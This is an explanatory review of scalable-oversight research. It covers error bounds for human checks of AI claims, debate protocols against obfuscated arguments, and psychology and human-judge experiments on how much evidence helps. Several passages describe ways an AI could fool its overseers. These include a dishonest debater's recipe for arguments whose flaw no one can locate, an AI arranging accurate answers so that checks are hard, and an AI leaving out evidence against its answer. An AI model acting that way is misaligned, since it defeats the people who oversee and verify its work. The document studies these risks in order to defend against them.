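The probability of accepting a wrong claim is at most Rₙ, and the probability of accepting a right one is at least Cₙ. Both bounds fall as n grows, because a longer review catches more wrong claims but also gives more chances for someone's mistake to sink a right one. Zhang and colleagues set a target for each kind of error and call the review lengths that meet both targets the *effective region*.

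In the worked example, q is 0.2 and the AI always responds adequately. The person does the first check correctly with probability 0.985, and that probability falls by 0.001 with each further check. The targets are to accept at most 10% of wrong claims and at least 80% of right ones. The last row below gives the overall accuracy that the two bounds guarantee if half of the claims are wrong.

| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
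|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims accepted, at most (%) | 21.2 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Right claims accepted, at least (%) | 98.5 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 86.1 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Guaranteed accuracy (%) | 88.7 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 89.0 |

The effective region runs from 2 to 11 checks, because one check lets through too many wrong claims and twelve reject too many right ones. Guaranteed accuracy peaks at three checks and then declines. Most of the decline comes from the rule that a single failed check rejects the claim, rather than from overload, although the person does tire slightly. A judge who repeated each failed check, or weighed it against the earlier passes, would reject fewer right claims.

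Zhang and colleagues also describe a version in which the judge can stop early. The judge starts with an evidence value of 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the judge divides the value by the highest chance that a wrong claim would have passed. The judge accepts the claim once the value reaches a threshold, here 10. The first pass raises the value to 4.7 and the second to 22, so the judge accepts after two checks, the minimum length in the region.

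If the judge divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the checks, adding checks leaves less effort for each. In an illustrative model, increasing the budget from 20 to 180 units of effort raises the top of the region from 4 checks to 10, while the bottom stays at 2.

Dividing the effort can still be better than spending it all on one thorough check. Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The judge could do the whole multiplication, or could draw a random string of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same string. This small check misses a wrong product at most half the time. The judge now aims to accept at most 5% of wrong claims and at least 90% of right ones.

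| Review, with the same total effort | Wrong claims accepted, at most (%) | Right claims accepted, at least (%) | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2 | 93.8 | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3 | 91.1 | Yes |

A judge who did the full multiplication perfectly would never accept a wrong product, but the model assumes a 6.2% chance of a slip. Each small check is weaker, but a wrong product has to pass all five. Five is the only number of small checks that meets both targets, because four could let through 6.5% of wrong products, and six or more lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for right products below 90%. This result depends on the mental load assumed for the full multiplication. If that load were half as large, the full multiplication would accept at most 3.4% of wrong products and at least 96.6% of right ones, so it would meet both targets too.

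The effective region can also be empty. Suppose a schedule has ten sessions and 100 requirements, and the organiser executes each check correctly 90% of the time. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong schedules and at least 80% of right ones. A random check may have only a 1% chance of hitting the broken requirement, so to meet the first target the organiser needs 332 passes before accepting. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a right schedule is 81% with two checks and 73% with three, so no review length meets both targets. Allowing more time for the same checks wouldn't help. Going through all 100 requirements once would show whether the schedule is right if the organiser made no mistakes, though Zhang and colleagues note that such an audit would need its own error analysis. Reviews outside the region may do better in practice than the bounds guarantee.

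All of this requires a justifiable value of c, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure in people. Because c has to hold after every possible dialogue, an average success rate isn't enough. The AI could, for example, give accurate answers but arrange them so that the check is hard to carry out. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

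They also report simulations in which one language model questioned another. The simulations did not compare different numbers of rounds, and the questioning model did not follow the prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of wrong initial answers and 67% of right ones without any change to the answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of wrong initial answers and 25% of right ones. Acceptance on that exam did not indicate that an answer was right, and there is little reason to expect that more questioning of the same kind would change this.

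### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

Cross-examination lets the judge check a single step because Bob knows where Alice went wrong. This relies on the assumption, already stated by Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption can fail. When they ran debates between people about physics questions, the dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

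Their simplest example uses a huge number, RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but the example assumes neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits the claim into two steps, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but can't say which. Splitting the steps further doesn't help, because almost every range the judge could look at contains no factor.

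The honest debater can present a proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest one can object that this proof, too, must contain an error somewhere. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says that some unidentified step in the other's argument is wrong. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably learn to recognise this particular trick. They found no similar telltale sign in the physics arguments, and they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they studied.

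In their recipe, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

Honest arguments can be just as long and depend on as many steps. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two, and less than half of each already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims. Even that may not be enough, because if a conclusion needs 30 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%. With 100 steps, it is 37%.

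How much a judge must check depends heavily on whether the honest debater can find the error. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is wrong. If the honest debater can point to it, the judge checks one step. If nobody knows where it is, the judge has to check 950,000 randomly chosen steps for a 95% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it.

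### Estimating where an error might be

One response is to require a complete argument in steps that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols of this kind in which the honest debater always succeeds with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an AI system might reach an answer by a short computation even though the argument a person could check is too long for it to write out.

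*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; a revision of a 2025 paper) keeps the argument short by changing Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
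4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction. The protocol measures his error by comparing each estimate with his estimates for the next layer of subclaims and, at the end, with the human judgment.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains little by challenging one of these estimates, because the subclaim she picks is probably true and Bob's estimate is then off by only 10 points. In the original form of debate, the same argument would usually have beaten Bob. The paper proves that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, using computing power not too much greater than hers. The computing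 power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each layer, so that number has to stay small.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps, small doubts about each one are enough to defeat it. The protocol therefore works only when Alice can find a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities affect the conclusion only slightly. If she can't, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right, so it prevents false acceptance but causes more false rejection.

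The guarantee is also weaker than the earlier ones. It is that training will reward correct answers on average over many questions, so a judge could still get a particular debate wrong. The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and the 2026 revision corrects it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because most published papers support it, and that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or not support it. If Bob checks one of those papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. After 11 random picks, the chance that he has missed every bad paper is at most about 4%. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support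 the claim, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 100 for an argument that needs all of its 100 steps. When arguments have several layers, the sensitivities multiply. With ρ = 4 and three layers, one run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a false claim, so 191 runs are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. Each run that reaches the end uses one human judgment. If each claim split into 99 subclaims at every layer, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments.

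They also prove that no other method can do much better unless it makes use of some structure in how people judge. With m human judgments, counting those the honest critic consults, accuracy on the hardest evenly balanced cases satisfies

accuracy ≤ ½ + m / (2ρᵈ)

where d is the number of layers. In the example, 95% accuracy takes at least 58 judgments. The ceiling rises in a straight line, from 62.5% with 16 judgments to 75% with 32 and 100% with 64. When a debater can point to the error, a few extra bits can take the judge from guessing to certainty. Here nobody knows where the error is, so each judgment can raise the ceiling by only the same small amount.

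Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar conclusion without a second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally able, or that one of them will be truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system has to convince the judge. The number of human judgments the judge must check is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share that could be wrong without changing the answer. For example, if the answer could be wrong only when more than 5% of the judgments are wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong judgment. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check all of them. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making such answers more robust by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority view.

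## Psychology experiments that gave people more information

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people use extra evidence, mostly by asking them to make a prediction from a few cues and then showing them more. None of the experiments below involved AI outputs. In several of the best known, every participant started with the least evidence and received more in stages, so fatigue, practice and attachment to an earlier answer grew along with the evidence.

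### Flat accuracy and rising confidence

Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 people with different levels of psychological training a case file about one man. The file came in four parts, each covering a later period of his life. After each part, they answered 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

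| Parts of the file read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 26.0 | 23.0 | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| Confidence (%) | 33.2 | 39.2 | 46.0 | 52.8 |

Accuracy barely changed, while overconfidence grew from 7 percentage points to 25. But all 25 questions were about the same man, and accuracy was close to chance even at the end. The readers may have overlooked useful evidence, or the file may have contained little that could answer the questions. We can't tell which from this experiment.

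In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Paul Slovic described a study of racehorse handicappers, who predict race results from past performance. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, gives the details of the design. Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want. They then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, starting with 5 variables and moving up to 40.

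Collins reports in *Additional information* that the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time whether they had 5, 10 or 40 variables. Each race had ten horses, so chance was 10%. Their confidence was 19% with 5 variables, close to their accuracy, but rose to 24% with 10 and to over 30% with 40.

The handicappers had chosen their five best variables first, so the later ones were bound to be less useful. We can therefore infer little from the result about cases where evidence arrives in random order, or where someone else has chosen the first five items badly.

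The average combines different individual results. Three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. These differences may be partly luck. A handicapper who is right 17% of the time picks about seven winners in 40 races, and chance could easily change that number by two or three.

*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces a passage from the talk which says that the handicappers often ranked the horses differently when they judged the same race twice, and more often when they had more variables. This may explain the flat average. The extra variables may have contained some useful information, but the handicappers may have lost the benefit by combining the variables less consistently.

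*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) found in three studies that confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. In one study, people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They started with six performance measures, such as average yards gained, and received six more at a time until they had 30. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while confidence rose from 68% to 79%.

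The five amounts of information should be enough to show the shape of the accuracy curve, but a rise of 4 points is hard to distinguish from no rise. Detecting it would take about 2,200 independent judgments at each amount, according to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues, though repeated predictions by the same people about the same games could reduce that number. The football result is therefore as consistent with a slow, steady gain as with a plateau.

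If six cues give 63% accuracy, then 30 independent cues of the same quality would give about 77% to someone who weighed them correctly. The real gain was smaller, probably in part because football statistics overlap. For example, a team that gains many yards also tends to score many points. Treating such statistics as independent could also have made the participants overconfident. Tsai and colleagues emphasize instead that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use the extra information.

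Art Markman, the psychologist who wrote the blog post, suggests that people also turn individual statistics into broader impressions, such as "a good running defence". With more statistics to choose from, they can more easily find some that support the team they already favour.

### Extra information that lowered accuracy

In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) describe four experiments on predicting professional basketball games. All participants saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but made participants less accurate. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money, though they still believed the names had helped them.

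The team names led people to rely less on the statistics, partly because people preferred to bet on familiar teams. Suppose the team with the better statistics wins 75% of games, so someone who always picks it is right 75% of the time. If the names lead them to pick the other team in one game out of ten, and those picks are right 25% of the time, their accuracy drops to 70%.

These figures are invented, but they show how a single extra cue can make judgments worse without causing overload. Two team names are easy to read and remember, but the participants gave them too much weight, and extra time would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

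### Extra information that helped

Other experiments found gains. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked some participants for a single best estimate of each quantity. Others gave a range that should have had a 90% chance of containing the true value. These ranges were too narrow, as they usually are in such experiments. With more information, the estimates became more accurate and the ranges wider, so overconfidence decreased.

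This is the opposite of what happened with the football fans. One difference is how the researchers asked about confidence. Giving a range makes people think about how far off they might be, while giving a percentage for a chosen winner does not. Conflicting evidence can also make people less sure, as the CIA chapter notes about analysts.

*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* tested what happens when people choose how much evidence they see and when an experimenter sets the amount. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously. In the first experiment, 183 people saw a crowded display of objects for four seconds at a time and had to say which type of object was most common. They could look as often as they liked, and looked 5.7 times on average.

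People who looked more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.42 between accuracy and the logarithm of the number of looks. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Actively open-minded people looked more often, which accounted statistically for their advantage in choosing the right type. But people who look more often may differ in other ways, so this experiment alone can't show that the extra looks made them more accurate.

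In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 220 people to two, five or eight looks. More looks still improved accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.17. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the first experiment had a wider range of looks. On the fitted line, accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points between two looks and eight. Open-minded thinking no longer predicted accuracy, so the open-minded participants in the first experiment probably did better because they gathered more evidence, not because they used it better.

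Eight looks were no better than five, possibly because people got tired. This could be a plateau, but with about 73 people at each number of looks and four judgments per person, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 10 points or more.

In a third experiment, also on American football, two hundred people predicted ten games. They could request up to ten facts about each game but asked for only about two on average. They were right 56.5% of the time and 70.6% confident. People who requested more facts were more accurate on the six games that the team with the better record won (a correlation of 0.31), but less accurate on the four that it lost (−0.50).

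The facts pointed towards the better team, so people who read more of them picked that team more often. This is sensible in the long run, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the weaker team wins. A researcher who tested only a few games could conclude either that more information helps or that it harms, depending on who won those games.

### Why the results differ

One difference is how much each new item adds. Each extra look at a display lets people count objects they missed, whereas the thirtieth football statistic may mostly repeat the first six. We would expect a larger gain from extra looks than from extra statistics even if people were equally good at both tasks.

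The tasks also differ in whether the evidence contains the answer. Someone with unlimited time could count every object in the display and be certain of the answer, but no list of variables is enough to predict the winner of a future horse race with certainty, because injuries, tactics and luck also affect the result. Forecasting accuracy can therefore level off well below 100% even when people use the evidence perfectly.

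The CIA chapter also distinguishes more detail from a better understanding of what the details mean. For example, an analyst assessing whether a military division is ready for combat can follow established rules, so accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. An analyst predicting another country's politics has no agreed rules to follow. More reports on factors already considered may add little, but a correction to an important fact or a better idea of which factors matter can change the judgment.

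People also seem to use fewer cues than they think. The CIA chapter describes experiments in which stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities and then said how much weight they had given each factor. Statistical models fitted to the analysts' predictions described their decisions better than their own explanations did. The analysts relied on a few factors and overestimated the importance of the rest. *Digital Identity*, a study of how people choose hosts on home-rental sites, cites earlier research in which people could accurately use only two or three cues at once. Its own participants rated hosts similarly whether they saw three or seven items of information, though the study didn't measure whether the ratings were right.

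The handicappers were overconfident despite years of experience, so expertise alone did not protect them. Feedback may matter more. Gruning and Krueger distinguish "kind" environments, in which feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, in which it is noisy, late or hard to obtain. They expect confidence to be a useful sign of accuracy only in kind environments. Handicappers learn who won each race, but they can't tell from the result which of their 40 variables they were wrong to rely on. Intelligence analysts get even less feedback, because they often never find out whether they were right for the reasons they gave.

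### How much evidence people expect to use

*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) found that people overestimate how much evidence they will use before they decide. In the first study, participants could look at up to 40 similar paintings. Klein and O'Brien randomly assigned some to say when they had decided whether they liked the style, and others to predict how many paintings they would need to decide. Everyone had already seen a collage of all the paintings and completed a practice trial. The average prediction was nearly five times the average number of paintings participants actually needed.

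| Judgment | Predicted amount | Actual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they liked a style of painting (paintings) | 16.3 | 3.5 |
| Whether they liked a vegetable juice (small cups) | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Whether someone had a bad quality (observations) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Whether someone had a good quality (observations) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Whether they liked a daily email service (days) | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Participants had little reason to decide early just to finish sooner, because those who decided after three paintings, for example, still had to look at all 40. The email figures come from people who predicted their own behaviour after the first day of a five-day trial. A later replication by other researchers also succeeded, according to FORRT's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*.

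Most of these judgments were matters of taste with no right answer, so the studies can't show whether people stopped too soon. In one study that did have right answers, participants earned money for guessing the winners of 20 US Senate elections after seeing photographs of the candidates for one to five seconds. Klein and O'Brien chose elections that the more competent-looking candidate had usually won, and people judge how competent someone looks almost immediately. Participants paid for extra viewing time that they didn't need. If the photographs had been less helpful, participants might have decided just as quickly and been much less accurate.

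O'Brien similarly says in Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize* that people find it hard to know in advance whether a judgment will need a lot of information or very little. If this applies to people who check AI outputs, the amount of material they ask for will be a poor guide to how much they use before deciding.

### The dispute about overload

*Not Too Much and Not Too Little* (2021), a paper on purchase decisions, describes several studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as people consider more information, spend more time or do more calculation. This inverted U is the usual picture of overload. Much of the early evidence for overload came from experiments on shoppers, and researchers disputed it almost immediately.

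Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, varied the number of brands people chose from and the number of facts about each brand. They counted a choice as correct if it was the brand that best matched the person's stated preferences. They reported that with more information, people felt better about their choices but chose less well.

But adding brands changes the question as well as the amount of evidence. A guess among four brands is right 25% of the time, but a guess among twelve is right 8% of the time. Suppose a shopper knows the best brand 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. The shopper will be right 40% of the time with four brands and 27% with twelve. Accuracy drops by 13 points even though the shopper knows the best brand just as often. Russo (1974) re-examined the results in *More Information Is Better* and concluded that additional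 information about each brand had helped.

Later experiments did find some overload. In *Information Load and Consumer Decision Making* (1982), Malhotra varied the number of alternatives and the number of attributes from 5 to 25, using five levels of each. He reported overload with ten or more alternatives or fifteen or more attributes. Jacoby himself argued in *Perspectives on Information Overload* (1984) that experimenters can overload shoppers, but that shoppers rarely overload themselves because they stop well before that point.

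Chewning and Harrell (1990) studied cue use more directly in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels and decision quality in a financial distress decision task*. Researchers can estimate how many cues a person uses by checking which ones predict that person's judgments over many cases. As the number of cues about a company grew, some participants used more of them up to a point and then fewer. Others showed no such decline, so there was no single number of cues at which everyone became overloaded. Using fewer cues doesn't necessarily make judgments less accurate, since a person might drop only the least useful ones.

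Reviews of related research on "choice overload" have also found mixed results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. These experiments mostly measured whether people made a choice and how satisfied they were, so they provide little evidence about accuracy. *Not Too Much and Not Too Little* concludes that simple or intuitive strategies can do very well when uncertainty is high, information is hard to get, time is short or there is a lot to process.

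That conclusion is about how people process evidence and doesn't imply that they should receive less of it. If a simple rule works best on a long file, a judge could apply that rule to the whole file. None of the experiments above clearly demonstrates overload, because none combined a fixed question and fixed evidence quality, random assignment to several amounts of evidence, and a test of whether extra time reduced the fall in accuracy.

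### When knowing less helps

Psychologists call it a *less-is-more effect* when people with less knowledge make more accurate judgments. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, explained it with a rule they called the recognition heuristic. If someone is asked which of two cities is larger and recognises only one of the names, they pick that one. The rule works because people hear about large cities more often than small ones, but it can't help someone who recognises both names.

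Suppose there are N cities and a person recognises n of them. For a random pair, let g be the chance that the person recognises neither city, r the chance that they recognise exactly one, and k the chance that they recognise both. Let α be the accuracy of the recognition rule and β the accuracy of whatever else the person knows when both names are familiar. Then

accuracy = ½g + αr + βk

The person guesses in the first case and uses recognition in the second and other knowledge in the third. The table gives the results for 100 cities when the recognition rule is right 80% of the time.

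| Cities recognised | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if β = 60% | 50 | 62 | 68 | 67 | 60 |
| Accuracy if β = 80% | 50 | 63 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

If other knowledge is less accurate than recognition (β < α), accuracy peaks before the person recognises every city. In the first row, the peak is at about 60 cities. If other knowledge is at least as accurate, recognising more cities never lowers accuracy.

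This is consistent with the theorem that extra information can't hurt an ideal judge. The person who recognises all 100 names has lost a useful cue, because they no longer know which names are obscure. Someone who learned the other names but remembered which ones they knew first could still apply the old rule.

These conditions assume perfect memory. If people sometimes fail to recognise a city they have heard of, the effect can occur even when α and β are equal. When someone who has heard of every city recognises only one of a pair, the cause is a lapse of memory, which doesn't indicate which city is larger. In one numerical example, a person who has heard of 70 of the 100 cities is right 64% of the time, compared with 62% for a person who has heard of all of them.

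Experiments have produced mixed results on whether knowing more makes people more accurate. Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that 52 American students were right 71% of the time about both German and American cities, although they knew much more about the American ones. Pohl (2006), in *Empirical Tests of the Recognition Heuristic*, asked 60 German students about cities in three countries. They recognised the most names in Germany and the fewest in Belgium, and their accuracy was 78% for Germany, 76% for Italy and 75% for Belgium.

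Results on soccer forecasts are just as mixed. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds (2011) found that Turkish students who knew very little about English soccer predicted English matches about as well as English students did. The Turkish students picked teams they had heard of or teams from cities they had heard of. But in *Forecasting from Ignorance*, Pachur and Biele (2007) found that experts predicted 77% of 16 international matches correctly, while laypeople predicted 65%.

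Most of these comparisons involve people who already knew different amounts, or questions about different countries. The researchers did not randomly assign the knowledge, so other differences between the people or the questions could explain the results. The basketball experiments by Hall and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of added information. In those experiments, familiarity reduced accuracy because better cues were available. Recognition can mislead people who already have good statistics, even though it helps those who would otherwise have to guess.

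### Evidence from a party that wants to persuade

Several of these results probably apply to people who judge AI outputs. Reviewers who read more may become more confident without becoming more accurate, so an organisation can't use their confidence to decide whether extra material is helping. A familiar name or a fluent phrase could also distract them from a stronger cue, as the team names did.

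The plateaus at 17% in the horse races and about 67% in the football games are specific to those forecasting tasks. An AI's answer about a document is already right or wrong, and a single passage may prove which, so extra evidence can raise accuracy much further than it can in forecasting. Participants in the experiments also chose between options, so the results do not measure false acceptance and false rejection separately.

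More importantly, nobody had chosen the racing variables or football statistics to persuade the participants. An AI system defending its answer can leave out evidence against it. Two experiments on one-sided arguments come closer to this situation.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students read the arguments for both sides. The others read the background alone for two cases and one side's arguments for the remaining four. All the students predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. The average prediction was 12.3 jurors after the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after the defendant's and 11.3 after both.

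Students who read one side knew that they were missing the other, and the arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background. Even so, they gave narrower ranges for their predictions than students who had read both sides, so they were more confident. Their predictions were less accurate when they had read only the plaintiff's side and equally accurate when they had read only the defendant's. (The test was whether students could predict other people's verdicts, not whether those verdicts were right.)

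In Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), *The illusion of information adequacy*, 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and recommended whether it should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and a neutral point. Each of the other two groups read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side. Of those who read both sides, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

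The groups with one-sided articles felt as well informed as the balanced group and were more confident on average (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Some of them then read the missing arguments. Their confidence fell to 67, and the overall share who recommended merging was about the same as in the balanced group. The question had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether their accuracy improved. It does show that the content of the extra material mattered more than the amount, because a second article of the same length with three more arguments for the same side would have given readers no reason to reconsider.

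Judges may be able to correct for some of the bias from one-sided evidence without reading more. The bias became much smaller when Brenner and colleagues had participants rate the relative strength of the opposing side's case.

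## Experiments with human judges of debates

People are usually more accurate when they judge a debate than when they hear a single advocate. But none of the experiments below randomly assigned human judges to different numbers of rounds, so they provide little evidence about how accuracy changes as rounds are added.

### A test with a threshold built in

Several of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its harder subset, *QuALITY-HARD*, contains the questions that a majority of five readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story. Of these, Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and dropped any that could be answered from one or two sentences of the story.

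This selection guarantees low accuracy after 45 seconds and high accuracy after a full reading. At four words a second, a person reads about 180 words in 45 seconds, less than 4% of a story. The test excludes questions that people could answer after a quick look, so it can't measure how often a quick look is enough. It also compares only two reading times, so it can't show whether accuracy climbs steadily between them or jumps at some point.

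Chance in the selection of questions makes the gap look larger than it is. Suppose 60% of hurried readers would get a question right. In a group of five, at least three would still get it wrong 32% of the time, and the question would then count as hard. A new group of hurried readers would probably do better on the selected questions than the first group. Michael and colleagues also estimated from the debaters' ratings that even a judge who knew the story would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct.

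### Early experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer to each question, drawn from a draft of QuALITY. In the first condition, the workers could only open the story. In the second, they could also see short quotations that writers had picked to support each answer. The third added an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. Workers rotated through the three conditions in a random, balanced order, and nobody judged the same question twice.

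Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. Time pressure probably doesn't explain this, because workers who saw the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three seconds longer than those who saw just the quotations. Workers who said they had read the arguments were also no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them. The writers produced the two arguments independently, so neither argument pointed out flaws in the other.

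In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues also tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, in different rounds of data collection. Accuracy hardly changed and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. This may not be a plateau, because even 120 seconds is enough to read only about a tenth of a story. In the main experiment, most workers answered before their 90 seconds ran out, so a longer limit may not have led people to read more.

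*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up experiment in which each side could reply. The 16 best judges from a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after reading the first arguments and again after reading counter-arguments, with new quotations each time. For comparison, they also judged questions with the quotations but no arguments. Judges could abstain, and partway through, the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding abstentions.

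| Material besides the story | When it paid to answer | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | At least 60% sure | 81 | 81 |
| Quotations and arguments | At least 60% sure | 78 | 78 |
| Quotations | At least 75% sure | 82 | 83 |
| Quotations and arguments | At least 75% sure | 82 | 83 |

Neither the arguments nor the second turn had a statistically significant effect. Under the stricter scoring, judges who read the arguments abstained less often the second time (22% instead of 26%), and the extra answers were correct. But almost the same thing happened when judges saw only quotations, so the counter-arguments were probably not the cause.

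This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring human accuracy after different numbers of rounds. It compared only two amounts, always in the same order, with a small group of judges. The judges could also look things up in the story, so they may have had little need for someone else's account of it.

### Judges who chose when to stop

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people from New York University, most of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round of a debate, each side could write up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The single expert in a consultancy had twice as much space. The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, replaced the experts.

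| Type of session | Sessions | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 362 | 84 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 127 | 78 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 402 | 74 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 169 | 80 |

When the experts were human, judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer 40% of the time. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months into data collection, when the group of debaters had also changed.

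Judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. For a typical story, 3.5% is roughly 175 words, which a person can read in about 45 seconds. Most readers given 45 seconds had answered these questions incorrectly, but debate judges got 84% of them right. The comparison is rough because the hurried readers chose between four answers instead of two, and the judges also read the debaters' arguments. Still, it suggests that how debaters chose and explained quotations mattered more than how much they quoted.

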